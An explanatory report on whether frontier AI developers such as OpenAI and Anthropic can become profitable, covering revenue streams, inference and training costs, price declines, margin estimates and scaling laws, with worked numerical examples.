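# Can frontier AI developers become profitable? Cost-efficiency, capability scaling and the revenue they need

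## How a frontier AI developer earns and spends money

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Google DeepMind belongs to a corporation that already earns large profits from search advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so it matters most for them whether building frontier models can be profitable. Most of the financial evidence also concerns these two companies.

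Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues, but neither is reliably profitable. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in a quarter when it brought in $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

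### Models, training and inference

Frontier AI models are mostly large language models, programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers or more, called parameters or weights. During training, computers give the model an enormous amount of text, have it predict each next piece, and adjust the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Further training rewards the model for helpful answers or working code. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

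Language models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for the input a customer sends and the output the model generates. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate working that the customer never sees and that OpenAI charges for as output. If the price is $10 per million output tokens, a 750-word answer, or about 1,000 tokens, brings in one cent. If the model first generates 9,000 reasoning tokens, the same answer brings in ten cents and costs the developer correspondingly more to produce.

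A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, while inference costs rise with use. The final training run is only part of the development cost. R&D compute, meaning all the computing used to develop models, also includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so a cloud company can serve it without paying to develop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap limits how long a frontier developer can charge a premium for a given level of capability.

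### Where the money comes from

The most familiar source of revenue is the subscription, a flat monthly fee per person, which developers sell to individuals and workplaces. Because the fee doesn't depend on use, the developer can lose money on a subscriber who runs the model all day, but it keeps almost the whole fee from one who forgets about it.

With pay-per-token access, the customer's own software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the bill depends on the number of tokens. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers paying by use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed ahead of its planned share sale. This kind of revenue can grow very quickly because customers can use more without signing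 a new contract, but it can shrink just as quickly.

Developers also sell through hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that build data centers and rent them out. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* notes that Anthropic offers Claude on Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A business with an Amazon account can buy Claude on the same bill. The cloud company usually keeps a cut, so a developer's reported revenue depends partly on whether it counts the customer's whole payment or only its own share.

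Advertising is the newest source of revenue. OpenAI shows ads to people who use ChatGPT without paying, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported $1 billion in annualized revenue from them less than 200 days after launch. That figure is a run rate, which You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) defines as recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. A company that takes in $250 million in one month has a run-rate revenue of $3 billion, even if no other month matches it. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the run rate of ChatGPT's ads at $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but neither figure is what the ads earned in 2026.

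Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry and discloses commercial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, lists five revenue streams for Chinese developers in *The finances of AI*. They include licensing fees, custom systems for governments and companies, and indirect income from the cloud and advertising businesses that the developers' models support. Indirect income also matters for Google, and it makes the profit on a model hard to isolate because some of the money is counted as revenue from other businesses.

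### Where the money goes

Most of a frontier AI developer's spending goes on compute, and R&D compute is often the largest single item. According to a breakdown by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Those numbers are based on press reports, and Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from the remaining $2.9 billion. The evidence is firmer for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. R&D compute took about 45% of MiniMax's spending and 59% of Z.ai's, while inference took 12% and 3%. A young developer with few customers will almost inevitably spend more on R&D compute than on inference, because it must build a model before it can serve anyone.

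The next expense is staff. Frontier developers employ few people relative to their revenue but pay them extremely well, with much of that pay in stock. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 stock awards at $6 billion, for a workforce that grew from about 3,000 to 4,000 in the second half of the year. Sales and marketing, offices, lawyers and administration together make up a much smaller share of spending.

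### An invented income statement

An income statement lists what a company earned and spent over a period. *What is an income statement?*, by staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains that the statement starts with revenue and subtracts the direct cost of producing what the company sold, which leaves gross profit. Subtracting the overhead of running the business then leaves operating profit. Gross margin and operating margin are these profits as shares of revenue. The small business in the SEC's example has revenue of $835,000, a gross margin of 70% and an operating margin of 45%.

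A frontier developer has the same lines in very different proportions. The figures below are invented and describe no real company.

| Line | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 100% |
| Inference | −5 | −50% |
| **Gross profit** | **5** | **50%** |
| R&D compute | −6 | −60% |
| Staff | −2 | −20% |
| Sales, marketing and administration | −1 | −10% |
| **Operating loss** | **−4** | **−40%** |

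This company has a gross margin of 50% and an operating margin of minus 40%. Gross margin counts only the cost of serving customers, so each extra dollar of sales leaves 50 cents. Operating margin also includes the company's other operating costs, and it is negative because of the $6 billion spent on R&D compute. If the company stopped developing new models but kept all its staff, it would make an operating profit of $2 billion a year for as long as customers kept paying for an aging model.

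Accounting rules make the loss look worse because they generally require a company to record research spending as an expense when it happens, instead of spreading it over the years in which the result earns money. The income statement therefore subtracts the cost of developing future models from this year's sales of existing ones. A developer that keeps raising its research budget can show a loss every year even if each model eventually earns back what it cost.

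Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's finances over the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship model. They put the gross margin at about 30%, against 60–80% for a typical software company. After staff, sales and administration, but before any R&D, the business roughly broke even. The estimate has a wide range and relies on press reports, but the estimated finances follow the same pattern as the invented company's, with a thinner margin.

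Gross margin also depends on which costs a company counts. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Suppose $2 billion of the invented company's inference goes to free users, and its accountants treat that as marketing because free use is how the company finds subscribers. Gross margin rises from 50% to 70%, but the operating loss stays at $4 billion. A company can also report an "adjusted" operating loss that leaves out some costs. If half the staff bill is paid in stock and the company excludes it, the adjusted loss is $3 billion.

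### Two uses for a better method

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. A developer can put the gain toward cost-efficiency, which means getting the same capability for less computing or money, or toward capability scaling, which means using more computing in development to get a stronger model.

Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, wrote that one of OpenAI's own models had helped improve its serving software and cut serving costs by 20%. The same cut would reduce the invented company's inference bill from $5 billion to $4 billion. Management could keep the saving, which would raise the gross margin to 60% and shrink the operating loss to $3 billion. It could instead spend the saving on R&D compute, which would leave the loss at $4 billion, and any benefit would come later as revenue from a better model. Or it could pass the saving on to customers through lower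 prices, which would gain the company nothing unless they used more in response.

Use often rises when computing gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described computing costs as plummeting while use rose even faster, so total spending kept climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Growth in use helps a developer with a healthy gross margin but increases the losses of one that sells below cost.

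The two uses also overlap. Friar points out that a better model can finish a task in fewer attempts, which makes the task cheaper even if each token costs the same. A more efficient training method makes bigger models more affordable without forcing anyone to train them, but competitors who do train them put pressure on a developer who keeps the savings.

### Why the answer matters, and how to test it

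Whether frontier AI developers make money matters to investors, and it also affects how fast AI advances. Compute scaling has driven much of the progress so far, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and keeping up the recent pace takes exponentially increasing capital. The largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. The money has to come from customers or from investors and lenders, who will want to see customers paying eventually.

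OpenAI describes its business as a loop in which more computing leads to better models, better models attract more customers, and the customers' money buys more computing. As evidence, Friar (2026) reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 while its annualized revenue grew about tenfold. Friar interprets this as computing driving revenue. But the figures would look the same if demand had been strong and OpenAI had bought chips to meet it, so they don't show how much revenue an extra dollar of computing brings in. It does seem clear that if revenue stalls, the next round of scaling becomes harder to pay for, and progress that depends on it slows.

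Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, says the central concern about Anthropic is whether its revenue can far outpace its huge planned spending on computing. A broader question, which can be answered with evidence, is whether the industry's revenue can grow faster than the cost of staying at the frontier, and do so for long enough.

The cost of staying at the frontier is what a developer must spend to keep its models competitive, so it depends partly on its rivals. It has been rising fast. Epoch AI's finance tracker shows total compute spending, including inference, growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

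Suppose the invented company's revenue triples each year for two years, its gross margin stays at 50%, and its staff and sales costs double each year. If R&D compute also doubles each year, the loss narrows to $3 billion in the second year and becomes a profit of $9 billion in the third. If R&D compute instead triples along with revenue, the loss widens to $9 billion and then $21 billion. In that case the company would never make a profit however much it grew, because R&D compute would stay at 60% of revenue and gross profit at 50%. To become profitable, it would need a higher gross margin or slower growth in its research budget.

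How long revenue growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. In the favorable case, R&D compute only doubles. But if revenue growth slows in the third year, so that sales rise from $30 billion to $40 billion instead of $90 billion, the company loses $16 billion because it has already committed to its research budget.

Costs can't keep multiplying forever. AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that a further acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. A slowdown that affected every developer at once might help their margins, since none would have to outspend the others by so much, but it would also give open-weight models time to catch up.

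## What it costs to run a model

Inference took half of the invented company's revenue. That cost depends on how many tokens a chip can process in an hour, which depends on what the chip does between receiving a question and finishing the answer.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer pastes in an 8,000-token document and asks for a 1,000-token summary. The request goes to a rack of AI chips that already holds the model's parameters in memory. Each chip combines fast arithmetic units with high-speed memory. Either the amount of arithmetic or the rate at which memory delivers numbers to the arithmetic units can limit how fast the chip works.

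During the first stage, prefill, the chips process all 8,000 tokens of the prompt in parallel. For each token, they compute numbers that the model will need whenever it refers back to that token, and keep them in memory. These numbers, called "keys" and "values", make up the KV cache. Without it, the chips would have to process the whole document again for every token of the summary.

In the second stage, decoding, the model generates the summary one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For each token, the chips have to move the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory to the arithmetic units, but they do comparatively little arithmetic with them.

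Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* analyzes prefill and decoding for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Prefill takes about a millisecond of the rack's time per customer, and arithmetic speed limits it. In decoding, the rack reads 500 gigabytes of parameters at every step, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds regardless of the number of customers, plus a little more for each customer's KV cache. Memory speed limits this stage, leaving much of the arithmetic capacity idle.

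This is why output tokens cost more than input tokens. If the rack serves 870 customers together, Epoch AI's figures imply that it spends about twelve times as long on an output token as on an input token. Developers also charge more for output tokens, but by a smaller ratio. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $2.19 per million output tokens and $0.55 per million input tokens for its R1 model in 2025, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

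Long conversations are expensive for a related reason. The KV cache takes up about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and grows with every token, so a 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The rack has to hold a cache for each customer it serves at the same time. A one-line follow-up late in a long conversation therefore costs much more to answer than the same line in a new one.

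### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of serving tokens comes down to one formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip price ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilization)

Utilization is a chip's actual output, averaged over the day, as a share of its output at full load. A chip that costs $3 an hour and generates 500 tokens a second at full load can produce 1.8 million tokens an hour. At 60% utilization it produces 1.08 million, so a million tokens cost about $2.78. The table changes one factor at a time.

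| Case | Chip price per hour | Tokens per second | Utilization | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 | 500 | 60% | $2.78 |
| Cheaper chip | $2 | 500 | 60% | $1.85 |
| Faster serving | $3 | 1,000 | 60% | $1.39 |
| Emptier chips | $3 | 500 | 30% | $5.56 |

The 500 tokens a second are output tokens. The chip also processes prompts during the same hour, so the $2.78 covers both, and the chip will generate fewer output tokens an hour if prompts are longer.

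Utilization is hard to raise because traffic falls at night. *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's API business by the research company FutureSearch, estimated that peak traffic in 2024 was about twice the average, so a developer with enough chips for the peak would leave half of them idle on average. It also assumed that OpenAI rented a third more chips than that to cover three months of growth at 10% a month. Together these give a utilization of about 38%, which would raise the example's cost to $4.39. Some developers try to fill the quiet hours by charging less at night, as DeepSeek did.

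Prompt length can affect cost more than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newest chips running Kimi K2.6 delivers about 400,000 output tokens a second in practice, or about 5,600 per chip, when prompts are 8,000 tokens long and answers are 1,000. At $3 per chip-hour and 60% utilization, that comes to about 25 cents per million output tokens. With 128,000-token prompts and the same model, chips and answer length, Epoch AI estimates that output is about 40 times lower, which would raise the cost to roughly $10.

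### Ways to cut the cost

Most of the techniques that engineers use to serve models more cheaply raise the number of tokens a chip can deliver in an hour.

Batching, which means serving many customers at once, lowers the cost per token the most. The chips have to read the parameters from memory at every step, however many customers they are serving. In Epoch AI's idealized model, the rack takes 0.87 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens for one customer and about 1.3 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens for each of 870 customers, which is almost 600 times as many tokens per second. Beyond 870 customers, the arithmetic units are fully busy, and a bigger batch only slows down each customer's answer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 customers.

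Caching saves the chips from processing the same prompt twice. It matters most for agents, which are models that work in a loop of taking an action, such as editing a file, receiving the result and deciding what to do next. Each turn sends the whole history back to the model, but if the KV cache from the previous turn is still in memory, the chips only need to process what is new.

The research firm SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on different chips. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. One setup with Nvidia's B300 chips reused 91% of the input from the chips' own memory. A setup with the older B200 chips, which have less memory, reused 73% this way and fetched another nearly 20% from slower storage. Poor routing can undo these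 savings. In one test on another model, the software sent returning sessions to chips that didn't hold their history, so the system reused 29% of the input when it could have reused 96%, and throughput fell to 0.6 times that of a simpler setup. Customers benefit from reuse too, since DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million cached input tokens, a quarter of its normal rate.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, do less arithmetic for each token. The developer divides most of the parameters into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, or 3%, for each token. The chips must still hold every expert in memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single server of B200 chips, so a company needs a larger machine to serve even one customer.

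Engineers can also store each parameter with less numerical precision. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. At 16 bits, it would take up two terabytes, and the chips would need four times as long to read it at each decoding step. But rounding the parameters too coarsely makes the model's answers worse.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation, which normally produces one token at a time. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass and keeps the ones that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that this makes decoding about three times faster but the whole process only 1.6 to 2 times faster, because prefill takes as long as before. Speculative decoding only helps while memory is the bottleneck, so engineers can't simply multiply its gain by the gain from ever larger batches.

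A more drastic option is to serve a smaller model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model may do worse on difficult tasks, but it has fewer parameters to read and multiply, so the same chip delivers more tokens an hour. FutureSearch estimated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, needed 82.5% less computing per token than the original GPT-4. That would make it almost six times as fast on the same chips. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the reduction came from a smaller model and how much from better software.

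Newer chips change two factors in the formula, since they cost more per hour and deliver more tokens. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The difference between chips can be far larger when they are serving a model. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300, a Blackwell chip, had 12 times the performance per dollar of the older H100 on one open-weight model. Part of that gain probably came from running the B300 at lower precision.

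Performance figures based on arithmetic alone miss much of this improvement. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, which Li built and explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Most of the growth in capacity to serve agents reflects the number of new chips. But dividing 4.6 by 2.6 suggests that each unit of arithmetic capacity now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This lowers the cost of serving agents if chip prices per unit of arithmetic haven't risen.

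### How fast prices have fallen

Customers have seen these gains as lower prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Over about three years, that price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The prices are per question rather than per token, so the figure allows for models that generate more tokens to get the same answer.

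In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. An earlier Epoch AI study, which tracked prices per token, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

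A standard economic price index shows a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from thousands of benchmark scores. The price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of roughly 10% to 59%. The price didn't fall during the first seven months of 2026.

The gap exists mainly because the two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones. Developers typically price new models close to the ones they surpass, so customers get more for the same money but don't pay less per token. The average posted price of the models in Zhu's data rose slightly.

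Zhu's figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding six whose questions may have leaked into training data made the estimated decline much smaller under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't establish that it had fallen. Those data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure.

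If a developer stops improving its models, competitors will sell the same performance for a small fraction of the price within a year or two. The evidence so far suggests it can hold its price per token roughly steady by continuing to release better models.

None of these figures measures cost, though. A price can fall because serving has become cheaper or because the seller has accepted a thinner margin. FutureSearch thinks OpenAI accepted a thinner margin when it cut GPT-4o's price in August 2024, less than three months after the previous cut. By then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama had become strong competitors.

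### Why bills rise while token prices fall

A customer's cost for a task is the number of tokens it uses times the price per token. If the price falls by half and the task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. At DeepSeek's 2025 prices, a chat request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about two thirds of a cent. A coding agent might make 100 requests to finish one job. If each request is the median size in SemiAnalysis's recordings and 92% of the input comes from the cache, the job costs about $1.60, more than 240 times as much as the chat request. Without caching, it would cost almost $5. Some requests would be much larger than the median, since one in ten in the recordings had more than 272,000 input tokens.

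Total corporate spending on AI was rising even as token prices fell, according to data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses, cited in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*. Quilici and colleagues date the change to late 2025, when coding agents took off, and write that business customers' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

Individual companies' figures are larger still. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or $75,000 a year for an engineer who spends the full allowance on 250 working days. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

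Total demand may be growing faster than the capacity to serve it. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and both its volume and one estimate of the worldwide total have been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, and Li's later figure for agents was 4.6-fold. The comparison is rough because much of the new demand may go to small, cheap models.

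Epoch AI expects that if demand outruns supply, prices for the largest models will rise and everyday users will move to smaller ones. That would fit Zhu's finding that quality-adjusted prices stopped falling in early 2026, though seven months is a short period and other causes are possible. Scarcity would also raise the hourly price of chips. Developers that had locked in older prices would gain, while those renting at short notice could lose whatever they had saved through better software.

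### How much is left on paid access

Developers rarely publish the margin on pay-per-token access, so outsiders have to estimate it with something like the formula above. FutureSearch made one of the most detailed estimates in August 2024, covering OpenAI's API business that June.

FutureSearch started from leaked details of GPT-4's design and worked out how fast Nvidia's A100 chip could read the model and its KV cache from memory. After adjusting for real conditions, it estimated that the original GPT-4 needed 28 chip-hours per million output tokens. OpenAI's customers had mostly moved to newer models that needed far less, and FutureSearch estimated that generating June's 530 billion output tokens took about 3.4 million chip-hours. At 38% utilization and $1.30 per chip-hour, with an allowance for some use of more efficient chips, the cost was about $10.2 million. Revenue was about $41.3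 million, which left a gross margin of 75%.

Then OpenAI cut GPT-4o's prices. Customers sent about nine input tokens for every output token they received, so a million output tokens and their input now brought in $32.50. Serving them still cost about $14.75, so the margin fell to 55%.

The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. If OpenAI's chips had been busy 60% of the time, June's margin would have been 84%. If GPT-4 had needed twice as many chip-hours, the margin would have been about 51%.

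In a critical review of its own work two years later, FutureSearch concedes that nobody can confirm or refute the 75% and 55% figures, because OpenAI has never disclosed a margin for the API alone. FutureSearch had also predicted that API revenue would keep shrinking because price cuts were outpacing growth in traffic, but annualized API revenue rose from about $500 million to about $3.3 billion within a year.

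The most useful correction is to FutureSearch's method, which compared the cost of a token with its price but left out the number of tokens per answer. Reasoning models then began using far more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer from a frontier model rose even as tokens got cheaper. FutureSearch now thinks its conclusion was too optimistic. Customers who pay per token pay for the extra tokens, but flat-fee subscribers don't, so the omission matters most for a business that also sells subscriptions.

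In 2025 DeepSeek published figures on the cost of running its models, which developers rarely do. It put the cost of serving V3 and R1 at $87,072 a day, assuming that it rented each chip for $2 an hour. If it had billed every token at R1's prices, its revenue would have been $562,027 a day. DeepSeek reported this as a profit of 545% of cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of about 85% of revenue.

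DeepSeek cautioned that its actual revenue was much lower, The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported. V3 cost customers considerably less than R1, DeepSeek gave discounts at night, and people used its website and app for free. The calculation includes the cost of serving all that traffic, but also revenue that DeepSeek never received. DeepSeek's margin was about 54% if it collected a third of the theoretical revenue, and 38% if it collected a quarter. It would have broken even by collecting about 15% of it. The assumed rent matters less, since the theoretical margin would still be 77% at $3 an hour per chip.

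DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that a company can serve a capable model for much less than its list price, but they give little information about what DeepSeek earned. They come from an efficient, sparse model at a company with modest traffic, so they don't transfer easily to OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI puts the gross margin on OpenAI's GPT models in 2026 at about 50%, but calls this a guess.

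### Free users and heavy subscribers

At the example's cost of $2.78 per million output tokens, a subscriber paying a flat $20 a month becomes unprofitable after about 7 million output tokens in a month. Someone who used a million output tokens every working day, like the average Meta employee in Epoch AI's estimate, would cost the developer about $61 a month.

Light users make up for this as long as there are enough of them. Suppose 100 subscribers pay a total of $2,000 a month. If 90 use a million tokens each and 10 use 50 million each, serving them costs about $1,640 and the developer keeps a margin of 18%. If five of the light users become heavy users, the cost rises to about $2,320 and the developer loses money. The average cost per subscriber can stay low for a long time, then rise within months when a new agent product turns light users into heavy ones.

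Axios describes low-cost subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidized products. It reports that in February 2026, 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans instead of the more profitable business plans. It also says that developers lose money on every complex query. This may well be true of heavy subscribers, but it is less plausible for pay-per-token customers, because no outside estimate for them is close to a loss.

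Free users account for a large part of OpenAI's inference bill but pay nothing. Suppose each free user generates half a million tokens a month, which costs $1.39 to serve, and one user in twenty pays a $20 monthly fee. The 19 free users for each subscriber then cost about $26 a month, more than the subscriber's fee. If the developer serves free users with a small model that costs a tenth as much to run, that cost falls to about $2.60. A developer with many free users therefore has a strong reason to invest in small models, cap free use and sell advertising.

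Limits on subscribers work in a similar way. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced usage quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to work at quieter times. This can save money even if customers use just as many tokens, because the developer needs fewer chips to meet peak demand and keeps the ones it has busier.

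## What it costs to build a model

Unlike serving costs, the cost of building a model comes before any customer uses it. Most of the money is spent on computing that never becomes part of a product.

### The final run and everything before it

Work on a new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the model's design, a different mix of training text or a better way to reward good answers. Researchers can't reliably predict which ideas will work, so they test them by training small models, then train larger ones to check that the gains persist. Some of the larger models perform worse than expected, and the developer never releases them. Developers also use chips to run existing models that write practice problems and sample answers, known as synthetic data. The final training run produces the model that customers use.

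Small tests can together cost more than the final run. If researchers test 200 ideas, each at 1% of the final run's scale, the tests cost twice as much as that run. Ten trials at a fifth of full scale would add the same amount again.

Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors to estimate how the company's 2024 compute spending was divided. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, at $5 billion.

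Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on R&D compute. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share would be 8%.

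That was one company in one year, and the documents included projections for the last quarter. Better data comes from the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the R&D compute spending in those accounts with the cost of the models that the two companies released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. They estimated the arithmetic that each model's training required and converted it to dollars:

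cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

Neither the share of peak nor the price is public, so Denain and Wu drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result varied.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
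| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For each dollar spent on the final training runs of released models, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai about $7 and OpenAI more than $9. MiniMax's figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

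These are shares of spending. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a bug, and the developer pays for them anyway, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, so its final runs should take up a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits this pattern. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's. I don't expect data from three companies, with wide margins of error, to settle the question, and Denain and Wu don't think it does either.

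Staff add to the cost. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of the listing documents, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff for every dollar of R&D compute and Z.ai spent 39 cents, including pay for employees who do no research. The ratio was probably higher at OpenAI, whose 2025 stock awards alone equaled about three quarters of the roughly $8 billion it spent on R&D compute that year.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

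The best-known training cost covers a single run. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave 2.788 million chip-hours for the official training run, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many readers compared this with the billions that American developers were spending and concluded that frontier models had become cheap to build.

DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries. The V3 run took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Renting those chips for a full year at the same price would cost about $36 million. If V3's run made up the same share of R&D compute as the final runs at the three companies above, the R&D compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million.

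This is still far below what OpenAI spent, and V3 was a very efficient model. But the fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of a single OpenAI training run, such as the roughly $400 million for GPT-4.5, not OpenAI's whole research budget.

### Why the next step costs so much

Developers spend more on each generation of models because the error in predicting text falls slowly as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. Cutting it by another 11% took ten times as much again, so each such improvement costs far more than the one before.

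An 11% drop in prediction error from ten times the compute may matter more than it sounds, because prediction error is only a rough guide to usefulness. Models have often gained valuable skills, such as writing working code, over modest drops in error.

The table shows what later models cost if a developer's first model costs $10 million and each new model costs two or four times as much as the last.

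| Model | Cost if each step doubles | All earlier models together | Cost if each step quadruples | All earlier models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | – | $10 million | – |
| 2 | $20 million | $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $40 million | $30 million | $160 million | $50 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $70 million | $640 million | $210 million |
| 5 | $160 million | $150 million | $2,560 million | $850 million |

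If the cost of a model doubles with each generation, each new model costs slightly more than all its predecessors combined, and if it quadruples, about three times as much. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

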